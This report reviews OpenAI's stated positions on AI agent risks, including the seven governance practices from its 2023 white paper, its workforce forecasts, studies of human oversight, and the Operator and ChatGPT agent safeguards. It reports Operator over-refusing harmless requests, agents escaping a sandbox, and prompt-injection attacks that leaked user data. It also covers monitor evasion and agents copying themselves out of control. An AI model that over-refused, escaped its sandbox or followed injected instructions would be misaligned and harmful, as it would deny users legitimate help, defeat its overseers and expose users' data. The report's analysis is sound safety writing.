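# OpenAI's public position on the risks and governance of AI agents

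## What OpenAI means by an agent, and its forecast that agents would join the workforce

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, also sells AI agents, which carry out tasks for users by visiting websites, running code, filling in forms and placing orders. A chat model answers in text and leaves any action to the user. OpenAI began to publish on the risks of agents in December 2023, more than a year before it released a product it called an agent, and has since changed parts of its position. This report examines how OpenAI says the risk differs when a model acts instead of answering, and how well that account fits the agents it later built.

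OpenAI first set out its position at length in a white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper defines agenticness as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...". It does not try to sort AI systems into agents and non-agents.

The definition has four components. Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than a classifier that only sorts texts into those two subjects. Environmental complexity concerns the settings in which the system can succeed, so a program that is expert at every board game has more of it than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is the ability to cope with the unexpected. A human customer-service representative,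 for example, handles strange requests better than rule-based software does. Independent execution is the extent to which the system reliably reaches its goals without a person stepping in. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than a car that needs a driver throughout.

Shavit and colleagues use a scale rather than a category because they saw no clear line between "agents" and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Developers were already adding tools to such models. Web browsing helped a model adapt, and the ability to run code helped it work alone. Each addition made the model more agentic along one dimension without turning it into a different kind of system. A scale also suits governance, because Shavit and colleagues expect to need more precautions as systems become more agentic. A rule that applied only to "agents" would lead to arguments about which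 products count.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* states that agenticness does not imply consciousness, humanlike behavior or a physical body, and that many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots. It also assumes that people set the systems' goals.

They then call agenticness an "impact multiplier" because they expect AI's effects, whatever those are, to come sooner, more often and more strongly as systems become more agentic. The phrase appears in their discussion of benefits, where they note that OpenAI's charter already defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's long-term aim, in terms of "highly autonomous systems". But a multiplier increases harms as well, and they decline to say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

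The white paper gives the example of a user who asks for help baking a good chocolate cake tonight.

| | Chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A recipe and a shopping list | Ingredients at the door, with a printed recipe |
| Who picks the shop and pays | The user | The agent |
| What a mistake looks like | A wrong line in a text | A wrong purchase |
| When the user can catch it | On reading, before buying anything | At a request for approval, if the product makes one; otherwise after the order |

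Shavit and colleagues also imagine the request going wrong. A user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The same misunderstanding would have done much less harm in a chat model, which would only have written something odd about flights, and the user could have asked again. They note that several parties could have prevented the purchase: the company that trained the model, the company that ran the product, the user, and even the airline, which could have required a human buyer's consent.

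Longer tasks make the problem worse. An agent often has to take many correct actions in a row, and the paper warns that rare errors can compound until failure becomes likely. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. A person doing the same task with a chat model can correct course after every answer, so errors are less likely to compound.

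People who use a chat model provide a safety check on everything it produces just by reading it. Delegating tasks to an agent removes that check, and the seven practices the white paper proposes are largely attempts to restore some of it.

Products followed about a year later. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), dated January 23, announced the preview release of an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser. In July 2025 the company merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also write long research reports, run code and reach services such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*. During 2026 OpenAI combined ChatGPT with Codex, its programming agent. At the start of September 2026, some weeks after its own agents had broken out of a test environment, it began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, a model it rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

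In 2025, OpenAI introduced a product meant to handle requests like the hypothetical cake. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four" among its sample requests.

### The forecast of January 2025

Less than three weeks before Operator came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in a blog post called "Reflections", "We believe that, in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the ..."

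The sentence makes two claims, and the second is much stronger than the first. Agents join the workforce as soon as some firms give them work that an employee would otherwise do, so a few good programming agents would be enough. To materially change the output of companies, agents would have to make a visible difference to what firms produce, and Altman didn't say how to measure that difference or how large it would have to be.

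The word "may" covers both claims, so nothing that happened in 2025 could have refuted the forecast. It still seems fair to hold Altman to it, because he was about to sell the product in question and the hedge tended to be absent elsewhere. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) quotes him as calling 2025 the year that "agents will work", without the "may". At the Operator launch, he defined agents as systems "that can do work for you independently", as transcribed in Willison's *Introducing Operator* (2025). That definition omitted the white paper's scale and its mention of reliability "in certain defined circumstances".

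Five weeks after "Reflections", Altman published a more guarded description in the post "Three Observations". He asked readers to imagine a software engineering agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would not have the biggest new ideas, it would need "lots of human supervision and direction", and it would be surprisingly bad at some things. He called it a "relatively-junior virtual coworker" and asked readers to imagine a thousand of them, or a million, in every field of knowledge work. This forecast, which has no date, is much better than the one in "Reflections", mainly because Altman says what the agent would be bad at.

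Neither post says much about what the agents' human coworkers would do. "Three Observations" says that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention, and Altman raises the idea of giving everyone on Earth a budget of computing power.

In the white paper, Shavit and colleagues argue that older AI handles some routine work well, and that agents expand what counts as routine because they can gather context and adjust when conditions change. This opens more jobs to automation. An agent might take over a worker's whole job, or it might make the worker's skills less rare, leaving them employed but in a weaker position. Shavit and colleagues also see possible gains, such as higher productivity, better education and access for small firms to expertise they could never afford. They doubt that the gains would spread evenly, since large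 firms can run more agents and train them on private data, and they ask for "active policy measures" to share the benefits.

"Reflections" presents agents entering the workforce in numbers as a milestone, while the white paper treats it as a problem for public policy. The two views are compatible, but someone who read only the forecast would not learn that OpenAI's own researchers had listed this among the effects "likely to require active mitigation by society".

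### How 2025 turned out

A year after the forecast, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, judged that it had failed. Programming agents such as Codex and Anthropic's rival product, Claude Code, had become good at jobs with many steps, but Newport thinks this skill did not carry over to other office work, contrary to the industry's assumption. No equivalent of Codex appeared for other occupations, and the general-purpose products were poor. In one case he cites, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who spoke of "overpredictions" in the industry and preferred to call this the "Decade of the Agent". Newport concludes that nobody yet knew how to build the digital employees that Altman had described.

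Usage also fell short of OpenAI's hopes. The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch and fell below one million within a few months. The peak was about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users at the time, but well under 1% of its 680 million weekly users. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of weekly users would adopt the agent. The company also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

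In December 2025 Altman told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that the postponed work included autonomous agents, although Newsday described these more narrowly as agents for health and shopping. Either way, OpenAI probably would not have delayed agents then if it believed they were already transforming its customers' output.

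Newport is persuasive about general-purpose agents but less so about programming, which he himself treats as the exception. Altman had promised only "the first" agents, so on a generous reading his smaller claim, that agents would join the workforce, came true in programming. Altman said as much in a June 2025 post, "The Gentle Singularity", writing that the year had brought agents able to do "real cognitive work" and that programming would never be the same. He offered no figure for any company's output, and there is very little evidence for his larger claim, that agents would change what companies produce in 2025.

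### The evidence by late 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since Newport wrote. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

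That is a large change in thirteen months. The index measures whether an agent can finish a self-contained project to a professional standard. It does not measure whether firms produce more, or whether an agent can hold down a job, which also requires deciding what the project should be and adapting when colleagues change their minds.

Two 2026 studies of programmers come closer to that. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

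Whether agents have "materially changed the output of companies" therefore depends on which output one measures. The amount of code has indisputably changed. The amount of finished software has changed much less, and there is little sign so far that customers are using more of it. It is unclear from Altman's sentence which of these he meant, but most people would take "the output of companies" to mean the finished product.

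OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

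The first of these numbers adds up agents' running time. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly points out, it does not measure how much an agent gets done in an hour. If a researcher leaves four agents running in parallel and three make no progress, the hours of all four still count. People have misread the number, including Kahn (2026), who took it in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day.

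OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed a human to intervene at least once. The analysis excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

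OpenAI concludes that it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This closely resembles the junior coworker in "Three Observations", which also needs supervision. OpenAI's experience may not generalise, because its researchers build these systems, work mostly in code, and do not pay list price. At list price, the median researcher's use would cost an outside firm about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days.

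### Altman's own verdict

Altman has since judged OpenAI to have been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), an account of an interview he gave at the Australian bank's conference that May. He thought the models were very capable but their adoption in the economy was "still very early". Asked whether AI was producing measurable gains for businesses, he said that it would take a little longer, and that he would be more concerned if people were still asking in a year.

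He went further in a podcast later in 2026. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes him as saying that the economy has "so much inertia" and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He also blamed the industry's products, which had not yet changed how people use computers. He did not mention "Reflections" or say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thinks were wrong.

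Altman and Newport agree that agents fell short but disagree about why. Newport blames the technology, while Altman thinks the technology was fine and that habit and poor product design held it back. The source who spoke to The Information gives Altman some support, saying that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent. But Newport is more convincing about 2025, when agents matched professionals on only one freelance project in forty. Altman's explanation fits 2026 much better, because agents could by then complete a substantial share of such projects and finished output had still moved only modestly, but this does not excuse the forecast for 2025.

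The white paper warned of adoption races, in which a software company that suspects its rival of using unsupervised coding agents feels compelled to do the same, and both end up with insecure code. In the May interview, Altman described the pressure his own researchers had warned about, and he seemed on the whole to admire it. He told the Commonwealth Bank audience that businesses had taken up AI coding tools so quickly because they realised that "if we don't get serious about this, we won't be competitive". He added that nobody had a playbook for deploying the tools fast while keeping people productive and secure.

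Altman has become more optimistic about jobs. He told the same audience that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level white-collar work, where he had expected more losses by then. He attributed this partly to how much people care about dealing with other people, which he concluded after letting an AI answer his messages and then going back to answering some himself. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he cited no employment figures and said of the risk he had once warned about that "it still may" come to pass. Reuters also noted that Amazon, HSBC and the host bank were among the companies that had announced they were replacing some jobs with AI. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke that same week of a "real possibility"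 that AI will displace labour on a very large scale.

Altman's correction concerns jobs that disappear. Shavit and colleagues also worried that agents could make workers' skills common and weaken their position even if they kept their jobs. A count of eliminated jobs would not include these workers.

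## The seven practices OpenAI proposed in 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* rests on the principle that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity may be a person, a company or another legal body, but not an AI system alone. Shavit and colleagues base this principle on an idea from the economics of accident law, that people take precautions against harms they expect to pay for.

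In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) described a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The passenger sued, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible but lost.

Deciding which human entity should be held responsible is harder. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product, connects the model to tools and gives users an interface. The user gives the agent a task. One company can fill more than one role. OpenAI, for example, is both developer and deployer when it sells its own agent.

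Each of these parties, like the airline, could have prevented the accidental purchase of a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, or one that asked what the user meant before spending money. The deployer could have blocked purchases that the user had not explicitly approved. The user could have refused to let a system known for mistakes make purchases. Shavit points out that when several parties could have prevented a harm, each can blame another, and perhaps none feels obliged to fix the problem. People may even blame a party that could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

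Shavit and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on a baseline for what each party should do, so that after an accident people can ask who failed to do their part. The paper offers seven practices as a first draft of this baseline. Regulators could require such practices, insurers could write them into contracts, and courts could consult them when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

### The practices and their weak points

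The first practice is for the deployer or user to evaluate whether the agent suits the task. One early deployer, building an agent to troubleshoot cloud computing problems, tested its information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. Shavit and colleagues think this helps but doesn't show whether the agent can chain the steps together, because rare errors compound.

The paper gives no numbers for this. If each step is 99% reliable, as in the earlier illustration, and errors are again independent, an agent would complete a fifty-step task about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 95% of the time. A deployer who tested each step separately would measure 99% reliability on each one and might well release a product that fails at the full task about 40% of the time.

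Real errors are probably not independent, and researchers disagree about the pattern they follow. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. In 2026, Ord concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data cannot show this. Agents tend to fail hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress are easier on average, and the average failure rate would fall even if the rate within each task were constant.

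Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied how failures unfold by having an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover. But it supports Shavit and colleagues' recommendation to test the agent on the whole task in conditions as close as possible to real use. They admit that such testing will still miss unusual situations, a problem that has delayed self-driving cars.

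If testing cannot establish that an agent is reliable, the deployer can limit what it does. The second practice is to require the user's approval for consequential actions, such as a large and irreversible payment, and to prohibit others, such as controlling weapons. A deployer can also make an agent stop periodically until a person reauthorises it. Shavit and colleagues warned that users may lack the context to judge what they are approving, and may become a "rubber stamp" if they face many requests. A capable agent might also get around a restriction, for instance by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action. Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, would hold highly capable agents, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 confirmed their doubts.

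The third practice, setting default behaviours, is mainly the developer's job, although a deployer can shape the defaults through standing instructions to the model. Users won't list all their preferences before asking for help with a cake, so the agent needs some common sense, such as assuming that people would rather it didn't spend their money. It should prefer the least disruptive way to reach the goal and ask when it is unsure what the user wants. But too many questions make the agent tiresome and may intrude on privacy, and a model that understands its user well may pander to them. A default against spending would not by itself have prevented the plane ticket purchase, since the user had asked the agent to buy something, but a clarifying question probably would have.

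The fourth practice, legibility, is for the deployer to show users what the agent is doing and why. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, and a user who reads it may notice a mistake in time. Shavit and colleagues warn that models sometimes don't rely on the reasoning they write down, and that agents may produce thousands of words per action, too many for anyone to follow. An agent asked afterwards to explain itself is likely to invent a justification. They also suggest keeping a ledger of actions, which slows the agent less than requiring approvals. But actions that a user can review only afterwards ought to be easier to reverse.

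The fifth practice is to have a second AI system monitor the first, since people will not read everything the agent writes. Either the deployer or the user can set it up. Shavit called this in many ways the most promising of the seven. But using the same model to check everything the agent writes may double the cost of running the system, and the cost rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss what a larger agent does. Competition on price also pushes deployers towards less monitoring. Text that hijacks the agent may also hijack a similar monitor, so that nobody learns of the harm. When an audience member proposed letting users have a rival company's model check the work, Shavit welcomed the idea. This would make the agent and monitor less likely to share a weakness, but it would not make monitoring cheaper. Monitoring also requires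 someone to handle sensitive data, and governments could turn it into a means of control.

Attributability, the sixth practice, is for harms that the other parties cannot or will not prevent, such as a scam that a criminal runs with an agent. Each agent could carry an identifier that leads back to its user, somewhat like a business registration. Deployers would probably have to build the identifier system, and outsiders such as banks could demand an identifier before a high-stakes transaction. Shavit and colleagues would allow anonymity in many other settings to limit surveillance. They expect bad actors to forge identifiers, and they concede that the scheme does little for victims who never deal with the agent directly, such as the target of a hacker who had an agent's help.

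The last practice is interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off. The deployer should make sure that the user can always do so, and the developer should train the model to put a requested shutdown above its other goals. The company that supplies the computing power is a backstop. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. For example, an agent that has invited two of five people to a meeting should leave behind a way of telling those two that the meeting may not happen. Any agents it has started must stop as well. As tasks grow more complex, cleaning up after a shutdown may itself require an agent, and some actions cannot be undone. Shavit and colleagues said deployers should keep agents away from actions they could not clean up after, unless the service is important enough to justify never switching it off. They also mentioned the worst case, in which an agent copies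 itself to computers that its operator does not control.

### What the paper leaves out

Shavit and colleagues say the seven practices together are not enough to fully mitigate the risks even from the AI systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones. They left out methods of training a model to follow its user's goals because those methods were changing too fast to codify.

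"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also leaves out the protection of agents against hijacking, although it expects this to be a significant challenge. It discusses such attacks only where they affect something else, such as monitoring. This is the most serious gap, because an attacker who plants instructions in a web page may turn even a well-tested agent against its user. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, became a central concern as soon as OpenAI sold an agent that browsed the web.

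Shavit and colleagues make no strong recommendations on liability. They note that if a diagnostic agent errs in a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor who used it, whereas for a consumer app, more may fall on the company that made the app. This is sensible, but the accountability principle requires that somebody answer for the harm, and there is not yet a baseline for identifying who. OpenAI published the paper alongside grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents' effects and how to make them safe. The grant programme has since closed.

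### Risks that no single party can prevent

Some harms would arise even if each party behaved reasonably. The adoption races mentioned earlier are hard to stop because firms in a hurry look only at an agent's average performance, and an agent that does well on average can still fail in rare cases that matter.

A second risk is that agents upset the balance between attack and defence. People can monitor computer networks for intrusions partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. That limit disappears if agents automate attacking more easily than defending, but defenders gain if agents make monitoring and response cheaper than attacks. Shavit and colleagues do not predict which will happen, but they recommend investing in technology that favours defence.

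Correlated failures happen when many agents break down together, perhaps because they share training data, a model or a power supply. In the paper's example, a lender's chatbots usually fail on 1% of cases, which a few employees handle. If all the chatbots stop at once, those employees face a hundred times their usual load. A manager would struggle to justify extra staff because the risk seems so hypothetical from day to day. The risk has since become less hypothetical. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all relied on models from three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

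### Making agents visible

The paper suggests watching the whole population of agents for such failures. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) develop this idea and several of the seven practices in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposing identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could come with a card that lists the agent's tools, permissions and any previous incidents. A bank could turn away agents that have no identifier.

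Chan and colleagues also distinguish monitoring from record-keeping. A monitor can block a harmful action as it happens without storing what the user was doing, and some cloud companies already offered something close to this. Monitoring without storage partly addresses the privacy concern in the white paper, but it leaves investigators with less information after an accident.

Chan and colleagues' most important addition concerns agents that have no deployer in the usual sense. When someone downloads a model and runs an agent on their own hardware, only the user can carry out most of the seven practices, and the user may be the source of the risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that computing companies and online services could enforce some of the measures. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, because a handful of computing companies dominate the market and monitoring their customers would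 mean monitoring much of society.

Shavit and colleagues also named the computing provider as a backstop and warned about surveillance, but they have no good answer for a user who runs a downloaded model on sufficient hardware at home. The accountability principle still applies to that user, but it can be enforced only if someone can find them.

### The evidence on human oversight

Approval and legibility both depend on people paying attention. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they often don't, and that showing them more information may not help.

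*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested legibility, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants had to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The researchers conclude that the standard record of an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". These are small studies of one agent, and a larger one might detect a modest gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is still troubling, because legibility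 is supposed to create trust only where the agent deserves it.

Professionals also seem to take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at one large company. The developers rarely watched agents work in real time, and many treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. But they put considerable effort into restricting agents in advance, planning with them, splitting tasks into small pieces and reviewing the results, in one case line by line. The white paper's practices cover restrictions and review better than joint planning, which may be more useful.

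The evidence on approvals is more discouraging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports concerning agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 cases the request showed a command but did not make its effect clear. These reports show how approvals fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often approvals work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

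Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the most ambitious criticism, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to agents lose practice at it, and so get worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. If a company then trains its models on users' approvals, tired users may teach the next model to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving reviewers regular breaks, planting known errors to see whether they catch them, and grouping related actions so that people can judge them together. They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a result to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. That is a fair distinction, but much of their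 evidence on lost skills comes from people's own reports and from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing. The feedback loop through training is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it.

Oversight sometimes works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human supervision helped agents resist manipulative websites, mostly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, supervising took more mental effort and left people feeling less in control.

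Shavit and colleagues anticipated much of this. They described users approving actions without properly reviewing them, raised the idea of minimum review times, and listed how to tell whether oversight is meaningful as an open question. They also intended the practices to work together, so that a monitor might catch a harmful action that a tired user approved. The practices are weakest in how they assign blame. If the baseline requires users to review consequential actions, a user who clicks "approve" for the two-hundredth time that day appears to be at fault when something goes wrong. An approval request can therefore shift responsibility to the user while doing little to prevent the harm. Shavit and colleagues warn against blaming people who could not reasonably have prevented an outcome, but their practices do not rule it out.

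### Liability and disclosure

Legal scholars have taken up the questions about liability that the paper left open. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains why the law governing human agents, such as brokers and employees, fits AI agents poorly. That law uses pay and penalties to keep agents loyal, but money may not influence an AI agent, which often causes harm through incompetence. This is a reason to aim incentives at the people and companies behind the agent, as Shavit and colleagues do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use the log of exchanges between user and agent to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Legibility would then have a second use, because a record that nobody read at the time could still help courts decide who is liable.

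*How to Count AIs* (2026) challenges the accountability principle. It argues that when nobody could practicably have prevented a harm, holding a human accountable "supplies no deterrence" and may be unfair. It proposes that people deploy agents through limited-liability companies, with the owners' stake at risk. Shavit and colleagues had partly answered this objection by arguing that holding people accountable even after they lose control of an agent would encourage them to build better controls beforehand. A user who could not have stopped the agent when the harm occurred could still have decided not to deploy it. This is convincing for a company that releases an agent to millions of people, but much less so for a customer who had no way of knowing the risk.

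The practices are of little use for assigning blame if nobody outside a company can check whether it follows them. Staufer and colleagues found that outsiders mostly can't. Of 240 entries on safety across the 30 agents, 135 were blank because the researchers could find no public information. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Four agents that could act autonomously had no documented way for the user to stop them. The Index records what companies publish, so some companies may do more than it shows.

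OpenAI does better than most on this measure. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, users can see the agent's reasoning and actions, must take part in certain steps such as checkout, and can stop it at any time. ChatGPT Agent was also the only one of the 30 agents to sign its web requests cryptographically, so websites can verify their origin. This provides a form of attributability, although the signature identifies OpenAI's product and not the person using it.

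Shavit and colleagues predicted the general problem, since they expected competition to reward companies that cut corners. They also said that AI developers could not and should not settle the baseline alone. But their scheme works only if the parties agree on it, and they propose no way to reach that agreement. In mid-2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* still described agent governance as being at an early stage. Staufer and colleagues doubt that voluntary reporting is enough and suggest that governments may need to require it.

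## Safeguards and warnings at the launches of Operator and ChatGPT agent

Operator read third-party web pages while logged in to its users' accounts, so OpenAI had to address prompt injection, which the white paper had set aside.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product in January, divides the risks by who causes them. A user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or a website may hijack the agent through prompt injection. OpenAI calls the user, model or website responsible "misaligned". The security researcher Johann Rehberger welcomed the scheme in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, but thought the term "misaligned" made attacks on users sound less serious than they are.

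### A purchase on Operator

OpenAI ranked tasks by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. In one of its examples, buying the wrong shoes is annoying, so Operator had to ask before completing the order. Operator had to refuse to buy shares because that could do more damage.

OpenAI trained Operator to refuse illegal purchases and some legal but high-stakes tasks, such as bank transfers or deciding on a job application. When a user asks it to buy something permitted, such as running shoes, Operator asks them to take over the browser at checkout and enter their card details. It takes no screenshots while they do so, and it asks them to confirm before it places the order.

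If a task takes Operator to a sensitive site, such as the user's email to get a code sent by a shop, Watch Mode begins, and Operator works only while the user is active on the page. A second model, the monitor, checks the screen for prompt injection, such as a product review that contains instructions for the agent. Operator should ignore those instructions, but if it doesn't, the monitor should pause the task and ask the user what to do.

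OpenAI tested most of these safeguards separately.

| Safeguard | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful tasks | Internal set of harmful requests | Not reported | Refused 97% |
| Refusing high-stakes tasks | Synthetic set | Not reported | Refused 94% |
| Confirmations | 607 tasks in 20 categories | Not reported | Asked 92% of the time |
| Training against prompt injection | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | 62% succeeded; 47% with written instructions alone | 23% succeeded |
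| Monitor | 77 injection attempts by testers | Not applicable | Caught 99% |
| Watch Mode | None reported | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI supports its use of confirmations with another test, in which the model attempted 100 typical tasks without safeguards and made 13 errors. Users could have undone eight of the errors within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

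OpenAI does not explain this estimate, but it is so close to the 92% rate of asking that OpenAI seems to assume users catch nearly every mistake they see. If they did, five serious mistakes per hundred tasks would fall to about 0.4. If they caught only half, 2.7 would remain. Given the studies of human oversight described earlier, 2.7 seems at least as plausible as 0.4.

The 31 prompt injection scenarios had already worked against some version of the model, so 23% is not the chance that a hostile web page would succeed. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught. But the monitor's 99% detection rate makes it look more reliable than it is. OpenAI reports that it once raised the rate from 79% to 99% in a day, after testers had discovered new attacks. Fixing the monitor quickly is valuable, but the increase suggests that it missed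 about a fifth of the test attacks until OpenAI had learned from them.

The monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If the alarms were independent, a task that passed through 30 screens would have roughly a 10% chance of a needless pause. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, relayed an example in which Operator stopped because a user had asked it to put the words "I can assist with any user request" on a meme.

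Operator also wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests on OpenAI's standard chat test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

### What outsiders found

On launch day, Willison doubted that the defences would hold when more people began attacking them. He advised users to start a fresh session for each task, provide payment details only at checkout and wipe the session afterwards.

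Rehberger proved him right within weeks. He showed that a hostile page could make Operator leak private details, such as a home address and phone number, from several well-known sites where the user was logged in. He reported the problem to OpenAI, and his demonstration later stopped working. Embrace The Red calls such defences "probabilistic" because they make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. Rehberger also found that the monitor had not adapted to his attempts after a few days, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of rapid updates.

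His result is consistent with the system card, which acknowledges that attackers would find new methods and that testers, who had to avoid causing real harm, might have missed the worst cases. But it shows that a high score on known attacks is a poor guide to how well the agent will resist new ones.

OpenAI replaced Operator's model in May 2025 with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should, including every financial transaction in the test. Unnecessary refusals fell from 30% to 13% on a test of agent tasks. Susceptibility to the old prompt injection scenarios fell only slightly, from 23% to 20%, and OpenAI kept the same monitor.

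### ChatGPT agent: more access and mixed results

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, reached far more people than Operator, which had begun as a preview for American subscribers paying $200 a month. The new agent was soon available on cheaper plans. OpenAI told customers that, even with stronger safeguards, its "overall risk profile" was higher than Operator's because it had more users and more tools, including a terminal for running code and connections to users' email and files.

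Combining the tools creates a danger that none of them poses alone. An agent that reads a hostile page and can also open the user's files may carry information between them. OpenAI therefore limited what the terminal could fetch from the internet and turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations so that attackers could not extract it. It kept confirmations, Watch Mode and automated monitors.

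OpenAI compared the new agent with both versions of Operator. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored planted instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Did not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
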